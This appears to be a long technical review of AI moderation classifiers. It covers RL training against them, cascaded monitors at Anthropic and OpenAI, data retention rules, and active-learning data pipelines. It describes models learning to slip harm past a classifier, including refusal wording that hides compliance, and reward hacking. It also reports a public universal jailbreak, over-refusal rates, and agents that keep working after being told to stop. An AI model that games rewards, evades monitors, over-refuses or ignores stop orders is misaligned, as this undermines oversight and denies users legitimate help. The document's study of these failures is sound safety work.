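To find the harm that the training classifier had passed, they used two reference judges, Qwen3Guard and the larger gpt-oss model. They measured that harm in two ways. The share is the percentage of all harmful responses that the training classifier confidently passed. The amount is the number of those same responses as a percentage of all responses to harmful prompts. An invented example with 1,000 responses to harmful prompts shows why both are necessary:

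| | Harmful responses | Confidently passed | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1.0% |
| Later, model A | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.4% |
| Later, model B | 50 | 20 | 40% | 2.0% |

The share of harm that the classifier overlooks rises for both models. It rises for model A because training removed noticed harm faster than overlooked harm, though users see less of both. Lee and colleagues call this concentration. Model B produces twice as much overlooked harm as before, which they call escape. Both models would seem to have learned to evade the classifier if we looked only at the share, and to have simply improved if we looked only at total harm.

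### Which rewards increased the overlooked harm?

The next table shows the amount of confidently passed harm in the two Llama runs. Each cell gives one figure per run, comparing the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299.

| Reward | According to Qwen3Guard (%) | According to gpt-oss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.48 → 0.54; 1.74 → 1.30 | 0.70 → 0.44; 1.12 → 0.72 |
| Probability plus helpfulness | 1.25 → 0.47; 1.43 → 0.47 | 0.45 → 0.41; 0.84 → 0.45 |
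| Yes/no | 2.41 → 3.93; 2.00 → 3.74 | 1.42 → 1.98; 1.49 → 2.16 |
| Probability plus second judge | 1.58 → 2.59; 1.65 → 2.27 | 1.03 → 1.11; 0.92 → 1.19 |
| Second judge only | 1.67 → 2.71; 2.17 → 2.60 | 1.03 → 1.17; 1.41 → 1.29 |
| WildGuard | 0.27 → 0.21; 0.16 → 0.21 | 0.95 → 2.01; 1.18 → 1.54 |

In the main run, which was the first with the plain probability reward, harmful responses fell from 10.3% to 3.0% of all responses to harmful prompts. Harmful responses that Jev confidently passed rose from 14.3% to 18.1% of the harmful responses but fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all responses, so they became more concentrated but less common. The team trained 11 models on Jev's probability, with or without the helpfulness score, including the Qwen model and some extra Llama runs with weaker or stronger optimisation. According to Qwen3Guard, harmful responses that Jev confidently passed fell as a percentage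 of all responses in all 11 models, and the fall was statistically significant in seven.

The yes/no reward used the same classifier, yet passed harm rose by 1.5 points in one run and 1.7 in the other. Both rises were significant. But success rates on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have concluded that the reward worked.

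This is probably because, as in the locked-door example, a yes/no reward gives the model no credit for improving a response that already passes. A harmful response that Jev scores at 0.05 gets the same reward as a refusal that it scores at 0.01, whereas the probability reward is higher for the refusal.

The evidence for the yes/no effect is fairly narrow. When the team split the prompts by subject afterwards, only the rise on medical and mental-health prompts was significant, and gpt-oss's scores showed no significant change on those prompts. The two rewards that used GPT-4o mini's yes/no verdicts also raised the amount on Llama, as measured by Qwen3Guard, but not significantly. Both lowered it slightly on Qwen.

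### When refusal wording makes harm look safe

The reference judges gave different results for WildGuard. The amount of harm that WildGuard passed barely changed according to Qwen3Guard, but according to gpt-oss it rose in both runs, and the rise was significant in the first. Most of the responses behind this rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe.

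Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, describe a weakness that may explain this. In WildGuard's training data, they found 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. A classifier trained on this data can learn to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety, whatever else the response contains.

Feng and colleagues tested nine guard models from six families. The weakness was most severe in guard models trained on data with this imbalance, but it also appeared in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. Smaller versions of a model were generally more affected. Two guard models whose training data contained more varied safe responses were much less affected. In the other seven, the researchers cut the failures by about four-fifths by switching off a small part of each network, which barely affected the models' ability to recognise real refusals.

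Reinforcement learning may therefore have found this weakness in WildGuard by trial and error. If so, Qwen3Guard was a poor reference judge for those runs because it has a milder form of the same weakness. gpt-oss may also have flagged harmless responses, since no human checked them. But both WildGuard runs ended with worse scores than the original model on StrongREJECT, another test of responses to harmful requests, which makes the gpt-oss result more credible.

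### Safety gains, refusals and helpfulness

The table below compares the finished models with the originals. The borderline prompts come from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of requests that sound harmful but aren't. gpt-oss judged helpfulness by comparing each model's answers to ordinary instructions with the original's, so the original scores 50% by definition.

| Model and reward | Successful HarmBench attacks (%) | Borderline prompts refused (%) | Wins against the original on helpfulness (%) |
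|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 28.7 | 28.7 | 50 |
| Llama, probability | 4.0; 15.3 | 25.6; 15.7 | 22.7; 34.1 |
| Llama, probability plus helpfulness | 1.7; 3.3 | 42.8; 22.9 | 59.4; 53.2 |
| Llama, WildGuard | 4.0; 6.3 | 59.1; 19.6 | 40.3; 45.2 |
| Qwen, original | 24.0 | 17.9 | 50 |
| Qwen, probability | 5.3; 4.7 | 47.8; 76.9 | 16.8; 19.7 |
| Qwen, probability plus helpfulness | 2.7; 11.7 | 70.2; 26.6 | 44.1; 46.5 |

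The probability reward made both models much safer but much less helpful. It also cut the average length of Llama's answers to ordinary instructions from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in the other. Adding the helpfulness score to the reward restored most of Qwen's lost helpfulness and made Llama more helpful than the original model. With this combined reward, no more than 3.3% of HarmBench attacks succeeded against Llama. Training took about six hours on one chip and cost around two dollars in fees for Jev.

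Over-refusal is harder to assess. With the same reward and starting model, one Qwen run refused 70.2% of borderline prompts and the other 26.6%. With a spread that wide, two runs can't show which reward causes the least over-refusal. All of these rewards gave the model credit for not refusing harmless prompts, unlike the guard-only reward in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, but three of the four Qwen runs in the table still refused more than twice as many borderline prompts as the original model.

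Results also varied widely within a single run. In one Llama run that used only the second judge, 73% of HarmBench attacks succeeded after 100 steps, 1.7% after 200 and 7.7% after 300. A developer who tested the model only once could have reached very different conclusions depending on when they tested it.

### What the human annotators found

Two people labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used the probability reward with a stronger penalty for drift than the main run had. The most important group was the 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial. Only eight of these (13.3%) were harmful according to the final human labels. Qwen3Guard had labelled 18 of the 60 unsafe, the category counted as harmful in the measurements above, and only two of those (11.1%) were harmful. Judged by the human labels, Qwen3Guard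 overstated the number of confident misses seven- to ninefold.

However, the annotators often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.21, not far above chance. One or the other called 20 of the 60 responses harmful, but they never agreed that a response was harmful. When they disagreed, the team used the label from an annotator it had chosen in advance. Using the other annotator's labels would have raised the count from eight to at least 12. If a response counts as harmful when either annotator called it harmful, Qwen3Guard overstated the problem only threefold.

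Some of the apparent blind spot may therefore be borderline cases on which people disagree too. By contrast, Lee and colleagues estimate that 0.1% of the responses that both Jev and Qwen3Guard labelled safe were harmful, after adjusting for how the sample was drawn.

The audit gives a rough idea of how much harm remained, but its sample came only from the end of training, so it can't show whether passed harm fell. The annotators read no outputs from the yes/no or WildGuard runs, so the evidence that overlooked harm rose in those runs comes entirely from the reference judges. If those judges overstate harm by the same factor throughout training, the direction of each change is still right. But training changes how a model writes, which could also change that factor.

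### Would larger models or other algorithms behave differently?

Lee and colleagues trained two fairly small models with one algorithm and updated only a small set of added parameters. Their runs were also short, and 300 steps of improvement don't rule out a later decline, because the large model's score in Gao and colleagues' experiments improved before it fell. A run with a higher learning rate, which changes the model more at each step, is mildly reassuring because its passed harm still fell from 1.91% to 0.77%.

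Other experiments suggest that a larger model doesn't solve the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to play simple grid games through text. Reinforcement learning widened the gap between the reward the models received and a hidden safety score.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* covers models with 2 to 32 billion parameters that answer questions about images. One of its rewards checked only the form of an answer and favoured refusal. A much larger model, used as the reference judge, classed 42.6% of the smallest model's answers as exploiting this reward, compared with 18.3% of the largest model's. But it also rated 54.9% of the largest model's answers as worse than that model's answers before reinforcement learning. Changing the reward helped more than adding parameters. When the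 reward also compared each answer with a reference answer, average quality improved at all four model sizes, and the largest model exploited the reward in 11.9% of its answers.

The choice of algorithm also affected how often models exploited the reward. In a stress test on models with up to 8 billion parameters, the researchers rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalised every other answer. GRPO was the most consistently resistant of the three algorithms tested, with 48–53% of answers exploiting the reward, compared with 67–68% for RLOO. The rewards came from fixed rules rather than a learned classifier, so the figures may not carry over to moderation. They are still a reason to repeat the Jev experiment with other algorithms, because GRPO may have made the probability reward look safer than it is.

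## How do classifiers monitor live traffic, and what may be kept?

However carefully a developer trains a model, it will still give some harmful answers. Once the model is in use, a classifier has to catch them while someone waits for a reply, so it has to be fast. Large systems therefore tend to use a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute runs before one that needs more.

### One exchange through a cascade

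Suppose a pharmacology student asks a chatbot how nerve agents affect the body. In a cascade like Anthropic's, the exchange goes through these steps:

1. As the model reads the question and writes its answer, a probe scores the text.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the student gets the answer with no further check.
3. If the score rises above the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier.
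4. The system combines the two scores and either lets the answer continue or stops it.
5. The company may also store a flagged exchange so that a person or a slower model can review it.

The probe's threshold can be low, because a false alarm at that stage only triggers a second check. But the second classifier checks only the exchanges the probe escalates. If the probe escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the second classifier stops 95% of those, the cascade stops about 93% of harmful exchanges, and improving the second classifier can't raise that above 98%.

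The average cost of checking an exchange is

$$c = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two stages and *e* is the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. In Anthropic's trial, the probe escalated 5.5%, so the second stage cost about an eighteenth of what it would have cost to run on everything. The probe itself costs almost nothing. Anthropic calculates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

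### Blocking now or analysing later

To block an answer in real time, the system has to classify the text before the user sees it. Waiting for the whole answer would cause a long delay, so Anthropic's classifiers update their scores at every token and can stop an answer partway through. The user keeps whatever has already appeared. Blocking also depends on the software around the classifier. In an early test, a bug in that software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which at first looked like a failure of the classifier.

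A company can instead analyse the exchange afterwards. The user notices no delay, and the company can use a slower, more accurate model, but the answer has already reached the user. Later analysis suits harms that build up over time, such as a fraud campaign, because the company can still suspend the account. It is a poor defence when a single answer could reveal something dangerous.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

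Anthropic introduced its first constitutional classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model used the list to write training examples of both kinds, which Anthropic then translated and rephrased for variety. To reduce false alarms, Anthropic added more harmless examples, collected from contractors rather than from real users.

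The 2025 system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. In an automated test, 86% of 10,000 jailbreak prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week in February 2025. It withstood attacks for five days, but by the end of the week one entrant had found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that worked on all eight forbidden questions.

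One weakness of this design was that the second classifier received the answer without the question. Anthropic's next version was an exchange classifier, which reads the two together. It was more accurate but needed 50% more compute. Anthropic then put a smaller classifier in front of it, and later replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe.

In the final system, the second stage doesn't simply overrule the probe. The system converts each probability to a logit, the logarithm of the odds, and takes a weighted average:

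$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe estimates a 90% chance of harm and the classifier estimates 10%, the combined estimate is about 55%. Averaging helps when two classifiers make different mistakes. Anthropic found that the scores of the probe and a separate classifier matched less closely than those of two separate classifiers, though all were trained on similar data. Pairing the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two separate classifiers.

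The table compares the four systems. Anthropic hired red-teamers, people who try to break a system's safeguards, and counted the serious weaknesses they found.

| System | Added compute (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.71 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 8.85 | 0.038% |
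| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 8.78 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.05 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports a fortyfold reduction in compute when the final system is compared with the exchange classifier alone, which used the most compute of the four. Compared with the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours and made 198,000 attempts on the final system, and found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. With only one discovery, and treating such discoveries as random events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 28 per million attempts. That range includes the figures for all three other systems. The final system clearly uses much less compute and is probably at least as hard to break as the older ones, but this test can't establish that it is harder.

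### What does a flag rate of 0.05% mean?

Anthropic measured the final system's flag rate in a shadow deployment, which means running a classifier on live traffic and recording its results without acting on them. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the system scored production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and would have refused 0.05% of queries. A shadow deployment doesn't inconvenience users, but it can't show how they would respond to being blocked, including whether attackers would try a different approach after a refusal.

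Anthropic's comparison of the 0.05% with 0.38% for the 2025 system probably overstates the improvement. In ten million exchanges, those rates would mean 5,000 and 38,000 flags. But the 0.38% was an increase in refusals, equal to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's announcement of the 2025 system, *Constitutional Classifiers: Defending against universal jailbreaks*. The 0.073% in the table, or 7,300 flags in ten million, is probably a fairer comparison. By that measure the flag rate fell by about a third, and both versions without a probe flagged even less.

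A flag rate is also different from a false-positive rate. It counts every flag, right or wrong, as a share of all traffic:

$$\text{flag rate} = r\,b + f\,(1-b)$$

As before, *r* is recall, *b* is the base rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. The same 5,000 flags could come from very different situations. This table assumes a recall of 90%:

| Harmful exchanges in ten million | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision | False-positive rate |
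|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 4,910 | 1.8% | 0.049% |
| 4,000 | 3,600 | 1,400 | 72% | 0.014% |

Nearly everyone the system stops in the first case is innocent, while most in the second are not. People have to read a sample of the flagged exchanges to find out which case is closer to the truth. Recall is much harder to measure, because in the first case the ten missed exchanges are scattered among almost ten million others. A low flag rate can also mean that the classifier is missing exchanges it should flag.

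The average also doesn't show whose requests get flagged. Anthropic found that its probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If 1% of exchanges concerned chemistry or biology, and almost all the flags fell on those, the system would stop about one in 20 of them. A working chemist would then be stopped far more often than the 0.05% suggests.

### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

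OpenAI also uses a cascade, but for biology and self-harm, its first stage consists of small, high-recall classifiers designed to flag anything on the subject, harmful or not. Safety Reasoner, the company's internal reasoning model, then compares the flagged content with a detailed taxonomy to determine how the system should respond. Anthropic's probe instead detects signs of harm at the first stage. A topic classifier has an easier task and may miss less, but it also sends harmless content, such as biology homework, to the compute-intensive second stage.

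This is one reason safety reasoning can take up to 16% of total compute in some OpenAI launches, or about 19 units for every 100 used on everything else. Anthropic's overhead is about 1%, but the difference doesn't show that Anthropic is far more efficient, because OpenAI's Safety Reasoner covers many more kinds of content, including images and video, and reasons in writing before it decides.

For image generation and its Sora 2 video model, OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner to check the output in steps and block unsafe results in real time. Elsewhere, Safety Reasoner sometimes runs after the user has received a reply, and OpenAI can still intervene if it finds something unsafe. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with strict policies and heavy use of Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the model.

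### Misuse that shows only across many requests

Some misuse shows up only across several exchanges. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the examples of espionage and data extortion campaigns, and people who send hundreds of slight variations of a refused prompt. Each message may score below the classifier's threshold even when the series is obviously suspicious. Examples in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) include people who coordinate across several accounts, and AI agents that continue a task after the user tells them to stop.

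Detecting such patterns requires a record of earlier exchanges, or at least of their scores. Repeated flags can be strong evidence. If a classifier flagged 0.05% of harmless exchanges at random, an innocent user with 200 exchanges would have about a one in 6,500 chance of getting three or more flags. But real flags aren't random. A toxicologist may trigger the classifier every day for the same harmless reason, and a system that only counted flags would treat the toxicologist as a serious threat. Someone has to read the flagged messages, which raises the question of who may keep and read them.

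### Filters as a condition of release

Classifiers now also influence which models the public gets. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cyberattacks and biology. Anthropic says these safeguards allow it to offer the model more widely.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. Amodei argues that whether people can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

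If weak filters can hold back a product, the company has a commercial reason to judge its own filters good enough, which makes outside checks more valuable. Amodei proposes that legislation require testing, auditing and evaluators embedded in AI companies.

### What Anthropic keeps from consumers

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists the retention rules for consumers. Anthropic removes deleted chats from its storage within 30 days. If the user allows training, Anthropic may keep the chat for up to five years with identifying details removed. If an automated system flags a chat as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

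The gap between those last two periods is a problem because Anthropic may still hold a score suggesting that someone broke the rules after it has deleted the text that would show whether the score was right. This can last for up to five years.

Flagged chats are also an exception to the training opt-out. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the clause in its *Anthropic Privacy Policy*: even if a user opts out, Anthropic will use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies or advance AI safety research. According to ConductAtlas, the version of the policy that took effect on July 8, 2026 keeps this exception, and Anthropic's summary of the changes in that version, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, mentions no change to it.

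Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), the company trained on consumer chats only if the user opted in or reported the material, or if the chat was flagged. It separated flagged text from the user's ID and used it to train both safety classifiers and "internal generative models", but it could reconnect the text to the user to enforce its rules. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) explains that in 2025 Anthropic began training on ordinary chats unless the user opted out, and could still train on flagged chats even if the user did.

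Anthropic's help page on storage says that if you turn off the model improvement setting, the company won't use your previous or new chats for future training. That passage doesn't mention flagged chats, so a user could easily miss how they are handled.

ConductAtlas objects that Anthropic alone controls the exception, since its systems decide which chats to flag. The objection is stronger if precision is low. In the first case in the table above, 4,910 of the 5,000 flagged exchanges are harmless. If flags like these trigger the exception, most of the people who lose their opt-out have done nothing wrong. They were also probably discussing something private, because the subjects that set off moderation classifiers include sex and self-harm. Anthropic's side of the argument is that it can't improve its detection of harmful content without examples, and people who misuse a chatbot would presumably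 opt out if they could.

### The 30-day rule for businesses

Many businesses had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic discarded their prompts and outputs after processing them but kept the results of its safety classifiers. From June 9, 2026, the company required prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days with Mythos-class models, its most capable, and with future models of similar ability.

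By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can read it through a controlled procedure, for example when a classifier flags something, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic automatically deletes the text after 30 days unless a safety system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

Many customers objected to the rule, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) lists their reasons. Some handle legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see. A business that lets another company hold its data may also have to notify all its customers and revise its contracts. Anthropic replies that the rule was never about training, and that it has never trained on business data without explicit permission.

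The same announcement introduced an alternative in which customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic and send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them. Until this is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the change as a retreat after pushback from businesses, and notes that OpenAI had announced a similar system in August.

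### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI doesn't train on data that developers send through its programming interface (API) unless they opt in. By default, it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or the prevention of harm requires it. These logs may include prompts, answers and classifier results. OpenAI keeps no such logs of text that developers send to its moderation service to be scored.

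Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs. OpenAI's newer option, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related exchanges without letting staff read them. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the full details. The table compares the arrangements for businesses that have or once had zero data retention.

| Arrangement | Where the text is stored | Who may read flagged text |
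|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | With OpenAI, encrypted | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
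| OpenAI, Safety Retention | With OpenAI | OpenAI reviewers |

OpenAI can impose either of the last two on a customer for particular models, after giving written notice. It reserves Safety Retention for investigating or preventing severe risks, which lets it keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. Under every arrangement, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse, because the law requires it to report such images.

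OpenAI argues that compulsory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and with their promises to the people they serve. But both companies agree that a system has to compare exchanges over time. That supports keeping records for a while, but it doesn't settle who should hold them. The newer arrangements suggest that the AI company often doesn't need to. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic keeps a consumer's flagged chat for two years when 30 days was enough for a business customer's unflagged traffic. Investigations and appeals might justify keeping flagged text longer, but two years is a long time to keep text that was flagged by mistake.

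Leaving the records with the customer also has drawbacks. The customer has to staff the review queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. If the person misusing the model works in the team that reads the alerts, no one may act on them. OpenAI's version guards against this a little better, because OpenAI still receives a signal it can act on. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers help confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but when those reviewers work for the customer, the company that built the classifier may never learn which of its flags were wrong.

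## How do flagged conversations become new training data for the classifier?

A flagged conversation becomes useful training data only after someone has checked whether the flag was right. A classifier trained on the previous version's unchecked outputs would tend to repeat its mistakes. So people label the conversations, but they can read only a tiny share of the traffic, nearly all of which is harmless. Active learning addresses this by using the current classifier's scores to choose which examples people should label next. Markov and colleagues' description of OpenAI's 2022 system is still the fullest published account of active learning on language-model traffic.

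Public datasets turned out to be a poor substitute for training on users' conversations. Public examples were mostly short texts from sites such as Wikipedia and Twitter, while the prompts OpenAI received were usually much longer. The team trained classifiers on three datasets and scored each one on production traffic using average precision, where 1 is perfect.

| Training data | Self-harm | Threatening hate | Graphic violence |
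|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.063 | 0.393 | 0.165 |
| The same, plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.086 | 0.570 | 0.093 |
| The same, plus 60,000 production examples | 0.621 | 0.851 | 0.443 |

The production examples raised the self-harm score about sevenfold. The amount of data probably doesn't explain this, since 69,000 synthetic examples had barely changed the score.

### OpenAI's selection cycle

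Each round of the cycle had six steps:

1. The team drew a large random sample of traffic from customers who had consented to this use, and masked personal information.
2. The latest classifier scored every sample in every category.
3. Three selection routes picked samples for labelling. One picked at random from the whole sample, one picked at random from texts that scored above a threshold, and one picked the texts with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
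4. The team pooled the selected samples and reweighted them for diversity.
5. People labelled the samples, and auditors checked some of the labels.
6. The team retrained the classifier and used the new version in the next round.

The reweighting keeps any one source from dominating the training set. The team grouped samples by metadata that the paper doesn't name and made each group's weight proportional to the square root of its size. If the groups were customers, one with 10,000 samples would get only ten times the weight of one with 100.

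### What each selection route can find

Suppose a classifier scores four messages for threats, and the high-scoring route takes anything above 0.8:

| Message | Score | Routes that can select it |
|---|---|---|
| An open death threat | 0.97 | Random, high-scoring |
| A victim quoting a threat to the police | 0.91 | Random, high-scoring |
| A joke between friends that might be a threat | 0.52 | Random, uncertain |
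| A real threat in unfamiliar slang | 0.02 | Random |

Selecting high-scoring conversations finds harm that the classifier already recognises, along with its false alarms. Selecting uncertain ones finds borderline cases, whose labels help train the classifier to separate harmful content from safe content. Neither method finds harmful cases that the classifier confidently scores as safe.

Random selection can find harmful messages that the classifier confidently passes, but very slowly. If threats make up 0.03% of traffic and the classifier confidently passes a tenth of them, a labeller would have to read about 33,000 random messages to find each one it passed. Random samples are still useful because they show how common each harm is. The other two routes deliberately select an unrepresentative set. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI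 Governance* (2026) notes that the selection rule directly determines what the labelled data covers.

Instead of sampling recent data at random, *DriftGuard* (2026) selects a mixture of likely misses, likely false alarms, uncertain cases and high-risk messages about identity groups. Identifying likely misses requires evidence besides the classifier's own score, and *DriftGuard* uses separate monitors to help choose the examples.

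### How much did active learning help?

To measure the benefit, Markov and colleagues ran the same training procedure twice, starting from 6,000 labelled public examples each time. In each of three rounds, the classifier scored 500,000 production samples, and the team labelled about 2,000 of them and added them to the training set. The team chose these samples at random in one run and through the three routes in the other.

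| Label | Random selection (%) | Active learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful category | 3.4 | about 40 |
| Sexual content | 1.49 | 25.53 |
| Violence | 0.48 | 9.92 |
| Harassment | 0.55 | 6.41 |
| Self-harm | 0.09 | 1.85 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The increase for threatening hate is roughly 22-fold. Three rounds give about 6,000 labels. At a rate of 0.03%, only about two of those messages would be threatening hate, whereas active learning would have found about 40. That is still few, but a classifier can learn much more from 40 examples than from two.

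The team left most of the harmful messages unlabelled. If 0.09% of the traffic concerned self-harm, each batch of 500,000 contained about 450 cases, and the team labelled about 37 of them. The labelling budget therefore limited the team more than the supply of examples did.

Active learning improved the classifier more than random selection did in every category, and the paper reports an improvement of up to tenfold for rare categories. Since average precision can't exceed 1, a tenfold improvement means the lower score was 0.1 or less. The experiment tested the three routes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The team left out selection methods that look for diverse examples, because those methods needed too much computation.

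### Checking the labels

Labellers make mistakes, and the borderline cases that active learning favours are probably the hardest to label. OpenAI held regular sessions to discuss disagreements and rewrote its instructions to settle them.

To measure label quality, auditors looked at 20 samples in each category. Labellers had marked ten as harmful, which let the auditors spot false alarms. The classifier had given the other ten a score above 50%, which let the auditors spot harm that labellers had overlooked. The team then calculated an F1 score for the labellers, treating the auditors' labels as correct. This audit can't reveal harm that both the labellers and the classifier missed.

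The team also used the classifier to check its own training data for errors. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the half it hadn't seen. They flagged examples where the model's prediction differed from the existing label. Auditors read a random portion of the flagged examples, and if more than 30% had the wrong label, people relabelled all of them. This works well for scattered errors, but if labellers have consistently misunderstood a rule in the same way, both models will learn the mistake and their predictions will match the wrong labels.

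A classifier can learn the wrong cues even from correctly labelled examples. To see which words the classifier relied on, the team deleted words from training examples until the harm score fell below 0.8. About 97% of the words and phrases this method identified were unsafe. The others included stray punctuation and some passages so long that the classifier had probably memorised them. Staff who tried to fool the classifier by hand found that it gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets. It also had trouble telling hatred of black people from dislike of black cats.

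### When does synthetic data help?

OpenAI also used a language model to write examples, since active learning can't start without a classifier and finds too few examples of some harms even after several rounds. To get varied texts about self-harm, the team filled a template with random details, such as the narrator's age, the kind of text and a word that had to appear. It also told the model not to use the phrase "self-harm", presumably so that the classifier wouldn't rely on that phrase.

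For rare categories, the team gave the model real harmful examples to imitate and had people label the results, which noticeably improved the classifier. The 69,000 synthetic examples in the table above were meant instead to correct bias. The team made them by inserting either a group of people or an object into the same insulting sentence, so that "Latino" produced a hateful example and "black blanket" a harmless one. These examples raised average precision for hate from 0.417 to 0.551, although the score for graphic violence fell.

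The classifier got worse when Markov and colleagues generated twice as many synthetic examples as they had labelled ones and took the labels from the prompts without human checks. If a prompt asked for harmful text, the result was labelled harmful even if the model had written something mild. Earlier studies had found such data useful, but they had very few labelled examples. Markov and colleagues suspect that the wrong labels did more harm than good because they already had a large, carefully labelled dataset.

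### Can a classifier label its own training data?

Automatic labels can work when the harmful examples change slowly. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JailbreaksOverTime* with a detector for jailbreak prompts. People labelled only the first month of a ten-month dataset. After that, the detector labelled new prompts each week, and the researchers retrained it on those labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 4% for a detector that was never retrained. It did as well as a detector retrained every week on human labels for all earlier prompts.

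This works because most new jailbreaks in the dataset were variations on old ones. The detector recognised a slightly altered prompt, learned from it, and could then recognise the next alteration, but it failed on completely new attacks. To find some of those, the researchers took the suspicious part of a prompt, combined it with other questions known to be harmful, and checked whether a chatbot answered.

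The result may be too optimistic for live traffic. The researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, and simulated the arrival of many jailbreaks from popularity votes on a website. An attacker who could watch the detector might look for jailbreaks it labels as safe, and weekly retraining would then reinforce the error.

### Sangfor's self-updating guard model

Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, has automated most of the cycle, but people still start it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has been the main way of updating the company's 1.7-billion-parameter guard model since April 2026. Sangfor uses live traffic mainly to find what the guard model misses, and the training examples are largely synthetic.

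Two kinds of threat trigger an update to the guard model. One is a new jailbreak technique, which disguises a familiar request, for example by rewriting it in classical Chinese. Sangfor's security team collects these techniques from customers, internal exercises, research papers and online forums. The other is a kind of harm that the model was not trained to detect, even when expressed in ordinary language. Sangfor learns of these gaps mainly from customers. A bank, for instance, might report that the model is letting through requests for gambling advice.

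The system also searches for conversations that are unlike the training set. It turns each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the ten most similar training examples. The novelty score is the average distance to those ten:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\bigl(1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x_i))\bigr)$$

Here *φ*(*x*) is the conversation's embedding and *φ*(*x*ᵢ) is that of a similar training example. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The system keeps a conversation if its score is higher than 99% of the scores that training examples get when compared with one another. This threshold would select 10,000 of every million conversations even if live traffic matched the training data. The system therefore groups similar conversations and sends the security team only groups of at least 30.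 The team decides whether each group is a new harm, a harmless change in what people ask, or noise.

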